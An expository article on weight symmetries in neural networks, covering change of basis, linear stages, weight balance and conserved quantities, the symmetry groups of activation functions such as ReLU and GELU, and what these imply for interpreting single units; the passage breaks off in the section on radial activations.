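# Weight symmetries and the choice of basis in a neural network layer

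## What a change of basis does to a layer's weights

A weight symmetry of a neural network is a change to its weights that leaves its output unchanged for every input. Nearly every network has such symmetries, usually an enormous number of them. Many follow from the architecture alone, so one can derive them before training. They matter for how networks train, for comparing or merging two trained networks, and for interpretability research. That research tries to explain a network's behavior through its internal parts, so it has to account for the fact that two networks can compute the same function with quite different internals.

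A layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to each resulting number. The output, h = σ(Wx + b), is the layer's activation vector, and each entry of h is the activation of one hidden unit, or neuron. Row i of W holds hidden unit i's incoming weights, and entry i of b is its bias. If the next layer begins by computing Vh + c, then column i of V holds the unit's outgoing weights. A common choice of σ is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

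Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases. Unit 1 has incoming weights (1, 2), unit 2 has incoming weights (3, −1), and the outgoing weights are 1 and 2. The input (1, 1) sends 3 to unit 1 and 2 to unit 2. ReLU changes neither number, and the output is 3 + 2·2 = 7. The input (1, −1) sends −1 and 4, ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output is 0 + 2·4 = 8. Take the activation function away and the second output becomes −1 + 8 = 7, the same as the first. (Without an activation function the whole network collapses to seven times the first input.)

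### Coordinates, groups and orbits

An activation vector with n entries is a point in n-dimensional space. A basis of that space is a set of n directions that combine to give every point in exactly one way, and a point's coordinates are the amounts of each direction. In the neuron basis, each axis is a single hidden unit. The computer stores activations in this basis, but the space has infinitely many others. Changing from one basis to another means multiplying the activation vector by an invertible matrix.

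A reparametrization changes the weights but keeps the network's output the same on all inputs. The textbook example is swapping two hidden units along with all the weights into and out of them, which leaves the input to the rest of the network unchanged (Reed and Marks, 1999, *Neural Smithing*). A layer of H units has H! orderings, so ten hidden units give 3,628,800 weight settings for the same function.

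Applying one reparametrization after another gives another reparametrization. The swap, the rescaling and the other changes discussed below also have inverses. A set of transformations is a group when it contains the do-nothing transformation, an inverse for each member, and the composition of any two members. The largest group that matters for a layer of n units is the general linear group GL(n), which consists of all invertible n-by-n matrices and so includes every change of basis. The permutations form a much smaller group inside GL(n).

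*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) classifies symmetries by how much they preserve. Some preserve only the training loss, or the outputs on a subset of the data. The strictest kind preserves the output for every possible input, and is the kind to use when studying what a network's function determines about its weights.

The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all weight settings that a given symmetry group can transform it into. All the settings in an orbit compute the same function. Two settings can also compute the same function without being in the same orbit, in which case the group leaves out some of the ways to change the weights without changing the function.

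### The recipe

To look for symmetries of a layer, multiply its incoming weights and bias by an invertible matrix A. W becomes AW, b becomes Ab, and the numbers that enter the activation function change from z = Wx + b to Az. What happens next depends on σ. Suppose there is an invertible matrix B such that

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z.

If there is an invertible matrix B such that the new activation vector is Bh for every z, then the new vector is the old one in different coordinates, and the next layer can cancel the difference. Replacing its weight matrix V with VB⁻¹ gives VB⁻¹Bh = Vh, as before. If no such B exists, no matrix placed after the activation function can recover h from the altered activations for every z.

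This formulation comes from Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*. They call the set of all A that pass the test the intertwiner group of the activation function. They also show that A determines B. Substituting the coordinate vectors (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on for z in the condition gives the columns of the matrix equation σ(A) = Bσ(I), where I is the identity matrix and σ acts on each entry. So B = σ(A)σ(I)⁻¹, provided σ(I) is invertible. One can then test A by computing this B and checking whether the condition holds for all z.

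In the example network, the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) adds unit 2's incoming weights to unit 1's. For ReLU, σ(I) = I and σ(A) = A, so the only candidate for B is A itself. The input (1, −1) gives z = (−1, 4). Applying A and then ReLU to z gives (3, 4), but applying ReLU and then A gives (4, 4), so no B works for this A. With no activation function, the two orders agree and B = A works.

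| Change to the hidden layer | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Outputs at (1, 1) and (1, −1), with ReLU | Outputs without activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 2) and (3, −1) | 1 and 2 | 7 and 8 | 7 and 7 |
| Swap the units | (3, −1) and (1, 2) | 2 and 1 | 7 and 8 | 7 and 7 |
| Double unit 1 | (2, 4) and (3, −1) | ½ and 2 | 7 and 8 | 7 and 7 |
| Add unit 2 to unit 1 | (4, 1) and (3, −1) | 1 and 1 | 7 and 7 | 7 and 7 |

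The last row is the interesting one. A linear stage tolerates every invertible A, while ReLU tolerates only reordering and positive rescaling.

In a deeper network, each hidden layer has its own matrix A. Layer i's weights are multiplied on the left by that layer's A and on the right by the inverse of the previous layer's B. Residual connections carry a layer's activations past later layers and add them back in further on. Godfrey and colleagues note that layers joined by these connections have to share one matrix, and that they know of no comparable identity inside a residual block.

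A further sanity check used a small trained image classifier with five layers and about 87% accuracy. One layer's weights and biases were multiplied by a matrix A, everything up to that layer was frozen, and the remaining layers were trained for another 50 epochs to see how much accuracy came back. The later layers recovered far more of the lost accuracy when A was a random reordering combined with random positive scaling than when A was a random rotation. The theory predicts this gap, since a rotation has no corresponding B for the later layers to undo.

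The recipe produces symmetries, but not necessarily all of them. It considers only matrices that act on the whole layer in the same way for any weights, and particular networks may have additional symmetries. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) catalogue several such cases in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. For instance, when two units have identical incoming weights, their combined outgoing weights can be split between them in any proportion. Showing that a list of symmetries is complete takes a separate proof, with conditions on the weights.

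### Why this matters for reading a network

Suppose someone reports that unit 17 of a network detects dogs. The report describes one axis of one layer. If that layer is purely linear, there is another network that computes the same function, but whose unit 17 is a mixture of the old units and detects nothing in particular. The report may therefore be true of the original weights, but it doesn't describe the function they compute.

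The example network has the same problem. Without an activation function, unit 1 computes x₁ + 2x₂, which is negative at (1, −1). After the change in the table's last row, it computes 4x₁ + x₂, which is positive at that point, but the network's output is unchanged for every input. With ReLU, the two harmless changes only renumber unit 1 (swapping) or rescale it (doubling). After either change, some unit still outputs zero exactly when x₁ + 2x₂ is zero or less.

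In the notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that if networks have something like the free rotations of linear factor models in statistics, there is good reason not to interpret single units. Unit 37 might represent Nonna Anna's face in one network while no single unit does in other, completely equivalent networks, so the neat arrangement would depend only on where the optimizer happened to start. Godfrey and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite for ReLU layers, whose small symmetry group might justify the habit of studying single units. Shalizi notes that their conclusion sounded backwards and that the matter needed rethinking. Shalizi's argument holds for a linear stage but not for a typical ReLU layer, which lacks such free rotations.

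A change of basis can also affect how similar two networks appear. Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers often compare two systems by asking which pairs of inputs produce similar activation vectors in each. Reordering the units doesn't change those similarities, but other symmetries do. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), then built wider networks that all computed exactly the same function. The similarity patterns of these wider networks could be nearly uncorrelated, while networks that computed different functions could have highly correlated patterns.

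### Privileged bases

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues say that a privileged basis occurs when some aspect of a model's architecture, such as an activation function like ReLU, encourages features to line up with the basis dimensions. (A feature, loosely, is a property of the input that the network represents.) In the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, the hidden layers of the feed-forward blocks have a privileged basis but the residual stream does not. The residual stream is the running sum to which each layer adds its output and from which each layer takes its input. Layers read from and write to it only through linear maps, so one can rotate the stream and rotate every matrix that touches it to match.

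*Toy Models of Superposition*, the follow-up by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), makes the same argument with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. If any invertible matrix M is applied to the embedding and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, the model is the same but its axes are completely different. The paper also warns that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that features lie along its axes, and that often they don't. A privileged basis is only the minimum condition for asking whether a given neuron is interpretable.

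A privileged basis can differ from the neuron basis. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, built activation functions that act along directions other than the standard axes and trained small image autoencoders with them. The activations gathered around the new directions and showed no alignment with the standard axes. Bird concludes that the standard axes look special solely because of the activation function. But Bird chose an optimizer and other training settings with no preferred axes of their own, so the experiment supports only the weaker claim that an activation function is enough to make directions special.

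### What the function fixes, what training picks, what people can read

People often use the word "privileged" without distinguishing between the axes the function fixes, the axes training tends to pick, and the axes that mean something to people. Weight symmetries determine exactly which axes the function fixes, but not which axes training tends to pick or which are meaningful to people. These can differ widely, as they do in the residual stream.

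The residual stream's axes can be rotated without changing the function, though the normalization steps in real transformers rule out more general changes. Yet the coordinate axes visibly stand out in trained models. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and found that in a typical layer about 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, their size would be spread over many coordinates and none would stand out. The researchers replaced the model's normalization with a version that has no preferred axes, and the outliers remained. They then rotated all the weights of this modified model, and its test loss barely changed, which confirms that the function doesn't depend on the axes.

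Their remaining candidate explanation was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. They called this explanation provisional. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested it in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter language model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which has no preferred axes. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and grows with the number and size of outliers. It passed 100 under Adam and stayed near zero under gradient descent.

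*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that training with Adam depends on the basis, because Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring then rotating gives a different result from rotating then squaring. Reordering coordinates or flipping their signs does not cause this problem. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The models in each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the matrices that determine where the heads attend differed by 56% in relative size.

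So training can pick particular axes even though the function doesn't determine them. Different training runs also tend to pick similar axes, but the effect is small. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched single axes of one language model to single axes of another, across 12 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The correlation was higher with the models' own axes in every pair, but much higher still with the best rotation the researchers found. The advantage of the models' own axes over a random rotation was close to zero in untrained models and grew over training.

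An axis could recur across models without corresponding to anything a person would recognize, so De Varda and colleagues tested for meaning separately, using targets such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's referent is. The models' own axes again did better than random ones but much worse than the best rotation.

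## Purely linear stages: every invertible change of basis is free

A linear stage is a pair of weight matrices with no activation function between them. Call the first matrix W₁, the second W₂ and the number of hidden units h. An input x produces the hidden vector z = W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. Now take any invertible h-by-h matrix g, and replace W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹. The new product is

(W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁) = W₂(g⁻¹g)W₁ = W₂W₁,

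so the output stays the same for every input. The symmetry group therefore contains all of GL(h).

If we remove the activation function from the example network and add unit 2 to unit 1, g has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The rows of W₁ change from (1, 2) and (3, −1) to (4, 1) and (3, −1), and W₂ changes from (1, 2) to (1, 1). The product W₂W₁ is (7, 0) before and after the change.

With biases, the origin of the hidden space is arbitrary too, because adding any vector d to the hidden bias and subtracting W₂d from the output bias leaves the output unchanged. The rest of this section omits biases.

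The matrix g has h² entries, and almost every choice of them gives an invertible matrix, so the group has h² continuous dimensions. At h = 512 this is 262,144 dimensions, compared with 512 for the positive rescalings of a ReLU layer of the same width. The example has 2² = 4 dimensions, which matches a direct count, since the network has six weights and two numbers determine its function, leaving four.

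GL(h) accounts for every pair of matrices with the same product if that product has rank h, meaning that its outputs span h independent directions. Suppose W₂′W₁′ = W₂W₁ has rank h. The rows of W₁ and the rows of W₁′ then both span the same space as the rows of the product, so W₁′ = gW₁ for exactly one invertible g, and therefore W₂′ = W₂g⁻¹. At lower rank, some pairs with the same product are not related by any g. The example's product has rank 1, and a W₁ with rows (7, 0) and (0, 0) together with W₂ = (1, 0) also computes 7x₁. No g turns the original weights into these, because multiplying W₁ by an invertible matrix can't lower its rank. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives a formula for all the weight pairs that fit a given training set as well as possible, including those that no g connects.

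### What stays fixed and what does not

The product stays fixed, and so does anything that depends only on it, including its rank, the input directions it maps to zero and the output directions it can produce. The inputs that W₁ alone maps to zero and the outputs that W₂ alone can produce also stay fixed. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) proves a version of this for low-rank factors, showing that the matrix that projects onto the directions a factor spans is the same for every g.

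A change of basis also preserves which quantities a linear readout can recover from the hidden layer. If a weighted sum of hidden units with weights p equals some quantity, the weights pg⁻¹ give the same quantity in the new basis. So if some linear combination of the hidden units equals x₂ in one basis, this is true in every basis, although the particular unit that equals x₂ in one basis may not equal it in another.

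Here are four versions of the example network, all related by changes of basis and all computing 7x₁:

| Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Hidden vector at (1, 1) | Hidden vector at (1, −1) | Angle between them | Output after deleting unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) and (3, −1) | 1 and 2 | (3, 2) | (−1, 4) | 70° | x₁ + 2x₂ |
| (4, 1) and (3, −1) | 1 and 1 | (5, 2) | (3, 4) | 31° | 4x₁ + x₂ |
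| (½, ½) and (½, −½) | 7 and 7 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° | 3.5x₁ + 3.5x₂ |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 7 and 0 | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 90° | 7x₁ |

For any h inputs whose hidden vectors are linearly independent, some g gives each input its own unit, which is zero on the other inputs. The third network's units respond this way to the two inputs here, so they look like a pair of detectors, but a change of basis is enough to produce that pattern. The sparsity of the activations and the lengths and angles in the hidden space are therefore not properties of the function. The importance of a unit isn't either, since deleting unit 2 changes the output of the first three networks but not the last.

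### Balanced weights leave only rotations and reflections

Training often adds a condition on the weights that doesn't follow from the function they compute, most commonly a penalty on the sum of their squares. The four networks in the table compute the same function, but their sums are 20, 29, 99 and 51, so they incur different penalties.

Suppose training minimizes a loss plus λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, with λ > 0. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁, and let ᵀ denote the transpose, which exchanges a matrix's rows and columns. At a minimum, the gradients with respect to both factors vanish:

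W₂ᵀG + λW₁ = 0 and GW₁ᵀ + λW₂ = 0.

Multiply the first equation on the right by W₁ᵀ and the second on the left by W₂ᵀ. Both now contain the term W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ, so the other terms must agree:

W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂.

This is the balance condition. Its diagonal entries require each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights to have the same length, and its off-diagonal entries require the dot product of any two units' incoming weights to equal that of their outgoing weights. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) prove in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* that the condition holds at every stationary point of the penalized loss, provided the unpenalized loss is differentiable.

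Suppose that g takes one balanced pair to another, and that Q = W₁W₁ᵀ is invertible. Balance after the change requires gQgᵀ = (g⁻¹)ᵀQg⁻¹, which rearranges to (gᵀg)Q(gᵀg) = Q. Since gᵀg and Q are symmetric with positive eigenvalues, the only solution is gᵀg = I. This means g preserves all lengths and angles, so it is a rotation or a reflection. These matrices form the orthogonal group O(h), which has h(h − 1)/2 dimensions, or 130,816 at h = 512. *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2025) contains the same result for chains of any number of invertible linear layers.

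Balance therefore removes about half of the freedom, because it fixes the lengths and angles in the hidden space but not the axes. It can also leave units unused. In the example, the smallest sum of squared weights that gives 7x₁ is 14, reached with incoming weights (√7, 0) and (0, 0) and outgoing weights √7 and 0. Rotating that solution by 45 degrees makes both units identical, each with incoming weights (√3.5, 0) and outgoing weight √3.5.

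### The quantity that gradient flow conserves

Even without a penalty, training doesn't move freely among equivalent weights. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under it, W₁ changes at the rate −W₂ᵀG and W₂ at the rate −GW₁ᵀ. By the product rule, W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ then both change at the rate −(W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ + W₁GᵀW₂), so their difference,

D = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂,

never changes. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove this for any two consecutive layers without an activation function between them, even when the rest of the network is nonlinear. (With ReLU in between, only the diagonal entries stay constant.) D is symmetric, so it contains h(h + 1)/2 separate numbers, exactly as many as the dimensions that balance removes from GL(h). Zhao and colleagues report a proof that factoring a matrix in two has no other independent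 conserved quantities.

D has rows (4, −1) and (−1, 6) for the first network in the table, and rows (16, 10) and (10, 9) for the second. The two networks compute the same function now, but gradient flow can never make their weights equal. If both then train on a new task, their functions will generally differ during training.

D also explains why networks can end up nearly balanced without a penalty. Small initial weights make D small, and gradient flow keeps it small. Each step of finite size η adds an error proportional to η², but Du and colleagues prove for matrix factorization that D stays small if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step. Under gradient flow, it drives D to zero exponentially.

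That guarantee doesn't hold for AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay that is used to train most large models. But Kobayashi and colleagues saw D approach zero in a small transformer trained with AdamW, and faster with stronger decay. They also compared the attention matrices that form linear stages in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Balance requires certain row lengths in these matrices to be equal, and they mostly were. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, looked at eight public models and found paired matrices that were somewhat out of balance. Equalizing their overall sizes took scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077. These last two checks concern lengths rather than the whole matrix D, but they suggest that trained attention layers are fairly close to balance.

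### When singular vectors single out axes

Picking out individual axes takes more than balance. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix M as USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular input directions of length 1, the columns of U are perpendicular output directions of length 1, and the diagonal matrix S holds the factors by which M stretches each input direction. These factors are the singular values. Every balanced pair with product M has the form

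W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ,

where R is orthogonal (with extra zeros if h exceeds the rank). Setting R = I gives each singular direction a hidden unit of its own. If the singular values are positive and all different, this choice is unique apart from the order and signs of the axes. If two are equal, the corresponding pair of axes can still rotate, an ambiguity that *W2T* (2026) notes when it uses singular vectors to put low-rank weight updates into a standard form.

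Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, studied this freedom in a linear autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct its input from k hidden units with no activation function. Without a penalty on the weights, it learns the space spanned by the data's top k principal directions (the directions of greatest variance), but GL(k) leaves the directions themselves undetermined. An earlier paper had nonetheless reported a theorem, backed by experiments, that the singular vectors of the trained decoder recover them. Kunin and colleagues read that paper's code and found that training had included a penalty on squared weights. They proved that the penalty causes the recovery, and the original theorem was withdrawn after they wrote to its author.

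They trained autoencoders with nine hidden units on images of handwritten digits, using either no penalty, a penalty on the product W₂W₁, or a penalty on the two factors separately. A penalty on the product depends only on the function the network computes, so it preserves the GL(k) symmetry. Only the penalty on the separate factors produced a decoder whose singular vectors matched the principal directions.

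Even then, individual hidden units need not correspond to principal directions. The decoder U√S Rᵀ has the same left singular vectors U for every R, but each unit can mix several principal directions, depending on R. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) gives each hidden unit its own penalty strength. At the global minima, this leaves only reflections as free choices of R, so each unit corresponds to one principal direction.

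The optimizer matters here too. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) analyzes linear networks in which each singular direction grows or shrinks independently of the others. Under gradient descent and Muon, an optimizer that acts on the singular values of whole weight updates, this independence holds for any orientation of the hidden axes. Under Adam, it holds only if the singular directions line up with the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights.

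A sum-of-squares penalty on the separate factors also changes the function. For a given product, the smallest possible sum of the factors' squared entries is twice the sum of the product's singular values, so the penalty shrinks those values and can set the smallest to zero. In a simple case that Kobayashi and colleagues solve exactly, a singular value s becomes s − λ, or zero if λ is at least s. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a corresponding trend in a language model with about a billion parameters, where stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank of the attention products.

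All of these choices rest on a measure of length. The first singular vector is the input direction that M stretches most per unit of length, but nothing in the function determines how to compare a unit of one input with a unit of another. For example, a function that copies two inputs to two outputs has two singular values of 1, so no pair of axes stands out. If we record the first input in units half as large, its numbers double. The same relationship then has singular values ½ and 1, with singular vectors along the two inputs, so the change of units has created a preferred pair of axes. Singular vectors are a reasonable convention when the inputs share a natural scale, but they don't show that the network uses those axes.

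### Equal functions with different hidden geometry

Braun and colleagues study how independently a linear network's hidden geometry can vary from its function. They describe the geometry with a representational similarity matrix, which contains the inner products between hidden vectors. Rotations and reflections of the hidden space do not change this matrix, but a general g does.

In one of their tasks, a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. The inputs are random vectors and the targets encode positions in the tree. Among the weights that solve the task perfectly, the researchers picked a set whose hidden vectors, plotted as points, form a picture of an elephant. This network's similarity matrix is highly structured but does not reflect the hierarchy at all.

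They then added conditions that each leave only one possible similarity matrix for the same function. Minimizing the sum of squared weights gives a matrix that reflects both the hierarchy and the similarities among the inputs. Minimizing the squared size of the hidden activations plus that of the outgoing weights gives a different matrix, in which items closer in the hierarchy are more similar. The two matrices agree if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

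Two networks can also compute different functions while having the same similarities between hidden vectors. If the outgoing weights in the example network change from (1, 2) to (2, 1) and the incoming weights stay the same, the network computes 5x₁ + 3x₂ instead of 7x₁. The hidden vectors don't change, so their similarities don't either.

This affects the usual ways of comparing networks. Braun and colleagues took random walks through weights that compute the same function and tried to predict one network's hidden activations from another's by linear regression. Success depended mainly on which extra conditions the two networks met, and much less on whether they computed the same function. A change of basis alone would not hurt such a regression, since g is linear. The regressions failed because the solutions differed in rank. Some hidden layers kept input directions that were irrelevant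 to the task, and those directions could not be predicted from a layer that had dropped them. A linear decoder fitted at the start of a walk also soon stopped working, although the network's output never changed.

They also found that robustness to noise in the weights favors the more orderly geometries, because it selects exactly the solutions with the smallest activations and outgoing weights. Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't favor them.

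These results concern which solutions exist, and Braun and colleagues set aside which ones training finds. Part of the answer follows from the conservation law. Gradient flow from small weights ends near balance, where the function determines the similarity matrix almost completely, so it would not arrive at the elephant. Comparing hidden geometries is therefore safer between networks known to be near balance than between arbitrary ones.

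### Where linear stages occur

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large model with fewer trainable parameters by freezing a weight matrix W and training an addition BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The r numbers that pass from A to B are the hidden units of a linear stage. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) gives r = 8 and 4,096-by-4,096 matrices as a workable setting for a model with 7 billion parameters. Each addition then has 65,536 trainable parameters, and the 64-dimensional group GL(8) acts on them without changing BA.

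That is a small fraction of the parameters, but it's enough to make rankings of the r components unreliable. Kim proves that, depending only on the basis, deleting one component can change the product by any amount from the product's smallest singular value upward. Kim's remedy is to score the addition as a whole, with a measure that is the same for every g. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) instead breaks the symmetry during training, with a method called BayesLoRA. On two language tasks, the method's ranking of components captured the learned update almost as efficiently as the update's singular vectors did, and much more efficiently than random orderings.

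Each attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text, has two linear stages. The product of the query and key matrices determines where the head attends, and the product of the value and output matrices determines what it passes on. In the standard design, each stage has a full general linear group of symmetries. Many recent models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which restricts the query-key group but not the value-output group.

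Kim shows that even the simplest of these changes can affect which attention heads get deleted when a model is shrunk. Multiplying a head's query matrix by c and dividing its key matrix by c leaves the output unchanged, but divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. Some methods for shrinking models delete the heads with the smallest gradients. Kim rescaled the heads of a sentiment classifier without changing any prediction, then deleted the 22 lowest-ranked heads from both the original and the rescaled model. The two deleted sets differed in four heads. One model kept an accuracy of 94.84%, while the other fell to 50.92%, about the level of guessing.

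In the transformer's residual stream, normalization rules out a general g because dividing a vector by its length is compatible only with rotations and reflections. Normalization that also subtracts the mean singles out one direction.

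## Finding the symmetry group of an elementwise activation

Putting an activation function between the two matrices of a linear stage removes most of the stage's freedom, and how much remains depends on the function. An elementwise activation applies the same one-variable function σ to each hidden unit. Finding its symmetry group means finding every invertible matrix A for which some invertible B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z. Godfrey and colleagues give a procedure that works for nearly any σ in use. They first show that A can only reorder and rescale units, then find the allowed scales by solving an equation in one variable.

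### Why A can only reorder and rescale

An elementwise activation σ applies the same function to every entry, so permuting the entries before or after applying σ gives the same result. Its symmetry group therefore contains all n! permutation matrices, each with B = A.

To see what else it can contain, write a_ij and b_ij for the entries of A and B. Entry i of the condition is

σ(a_i1 z_1 + … + a_in z_n) = b_i1 σ(z_1) + … + b_in σ(z_n).

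Now differentiate both sides with respect to z_j. Only one term on the right contains z_j, so

a_ij σ′(a_i1 z_1 + … + a_in z_n) = b_ij σ′(z_j).

If row i of A had two nonzero entries, a_ij and a_ik, we could hold z_j fixed and vary z_k. The right side doesn't contain z_k, so it would stay constant. On the left, the argument of σ′ would take every real value, because a_ik isn't zero. So σ′ would be constant, and σ would be a straight line.

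For any other σ, then, each row of A has at most one nonzero entry. Since A is invertible, it has no zero row or column, so its n nonzero entries must lie in n different columns. So A = PD, where P is a permutation matrix and D is an invertible diagonal matrix. The proof requires σ to be continuous, and differentiable except at finitely many points. ReLU is not differentiable at zero, but we can choose z to avoid that point.

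The matrix g with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which adds unit 2 to unit 1, leads to this contradiction. At z = (−1, 4), the sum z₁ + z₂ is 3, so ReLU(z₁ + z₂) has slope 1 in z₂. At z = (−5, 4), the sum is −1, so the slope is 0. The right side of the derivative equation equals b₁₂ at both points, so b₁₂ would have to be both 1 and 0. This is why g changed the example network's ReLU output at (1, −1), where z = (−1, 4), from 8 to 7.

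A matrix of the form PD with positive scales leaves the output unchanged. For example, the matrix A with rows (0, 2) and (3, 0) swaps the two units, doubling the old unit 2 and tripling the old unit 1. The incoming weights become (6, −2) and (3, 6), and the outgoing weights become 1 and ⅓. The output is still 4 + 9/3 = 7 at (1, 1) and 8 + 0 = 8 at (1, −1).

The derivative equation also determines the shape of B. Wherever a_ij is zero, b_ij σ′(z_j) must be zero for every z_j, so b_ij is zero unless σ is constant. B therefore has its nonzero entries in the same places as A, and the condition splits into a separate equation for each unit:

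σ(λx) = μσ(x) for every number x.

Here we multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by λ, then divide its outgoing weights by μ.

### The scales that each activation allows

For ReLU, a negative λ fails at x = −1, where ReLU(λx) is the positive number −λ but μReLU(x) is zero. Any positive λ works with μ = λ, because ReLU(λx) = λReLU(x). This gives the permutation-and-scaling group.

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a slope s instead of setting them to zero. Positive scales work as they do for ReLU. If λ is negative, setting x = 1 gives sλ = μ and setting x = −1 gives λ = sμ, so s² = 1. When s = 1, the function is the identity, so every invertible matrix is allowed. When s = −1, it is the absolute value, which allows sign changes as well as positive scales. For any other slope, the group is the same as ReLU's.

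tanh rises from −1 to 1. As x goes to infinity in tanh(λx) = μ tanh(x), the left side approaches 1 or −1 and the right side approaches μ. So μ is 1 or −1, and since tanh is odd and strictly increasing, λ must equal μ. Flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together therefore preserves the network's function, but changing their size does not.

GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, is xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The condition is λxΦ(λx) = μxΦ(x). Dividing by λx gives Φ(λx) = cΦ(x), with c = μ/λ. As x approaches zero, both Φ(λx) and Φ(x) approach ½, so c = 1. Since Φ is strictly increasing, Φ(λx) = Φ(x) implies λ = 1. GELU therefore allows only reordering. The same argument applies to SiLU, which is x times the sigmoid function s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For the sigmoid itself, setting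 x = 0 gives μ = 1, and λ = 1 follows.

Powers, σ(x) = xᵈ, allow many more scalings. Any nonzero λ works, with μ = λᵈ, because (λx)ᵈ = λᵈxᵈ. For instance, doubling the incoming weights of a squaring unit can be offset by dividing its outgoing weights by 4. Adding a single term can remove this freedom. For σ(x) = x + x², the linear term requires μ = λ and the quadratic term requires μ = λ², which leaves only λ = 1.

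The table lists these results and two more. The Gaussian bump e^(−x²/2) depends only on the absolute value of x, so flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias leaves its output unchanged, and the outgoing weights don't need to change. The activation in the last row isn't elementwise, because it depends on the length of the whole vector.

| Activation | Allowed matrices A | Matching matrix B | Freedom with n units |
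|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | A | n² continuous dimensions |
| ReLU | PD, positive scales | A | n! orders, n scales |
| Leaky ReLU, slope other than 1 or −1 | PD, positive scales | A | n! orders, n scales |
| xᵈ, d at least 2 | PD, any nonzero scales | A with each entry raised to the power d | n! orders, n scales, signs |
| tanh | PD, scales 1 or −1 | A | 2ⁿn! matrices |
| Gaussian bump | PD, scales 1 or −1 | A with signs removed | 2ⁿn! matrices |
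| Sigmoid | P only | A | n! matrices |
| GELU, SiLU | P only | A | n! matrices |
| g(length of z) × z, typical g | Rotations and reflections | A | n(n − 1)/2 continuous dimensions |

These are the changes that work for all weights, and a particular network may allow others.

*A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (Pacini, Dong and colleagues, 2024) addresses the stricter question of which elementwise activations commute with which matrices, so that σ(Az) = Aσ(z). It extends a partial answer by Wood and Shawe-Taylor (1996). The paper proves that, for activations that are not straight lines, the largest possible groups come in only five kinds. All five contain the permutations, but they allow different scales: 1 alone, 1 and −1, all positive numbers, the powers of some fixed number b, or those powers with either sign.

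The activation f(x) = x(2 + sin(2π log₂|x|)), with f(0) = 0, restricts positive scales to powers of b = 2. Doubling x adds 1 to the logarithm, which moves the sine by one full period, so f(2x) = 2f(x). Tripling x shifts the sine by a non-whole number of periods, so f(3x) is generally not 3f(x). A layer with this activation allows doubling, halving and sign flips, but not tripling. The stricter condition μ = λ also gives smaller groups for powers. For x³, scaling the input by λ scales the output by μ = λ³, so only λ = 1 and λ = −1 satisfy the condition.

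### Activations that depend on the vector's length

The neuron axes matter because σ acts on each coordinate separately. A radial activation does not. It has the form f(z) = g(‖z‖)z, where ‖z‖ is the length of the whole activation vector, so it stretches or shrinks the vector without turning it. If Q is a rotation or reflection, Qz has the same length as z, and

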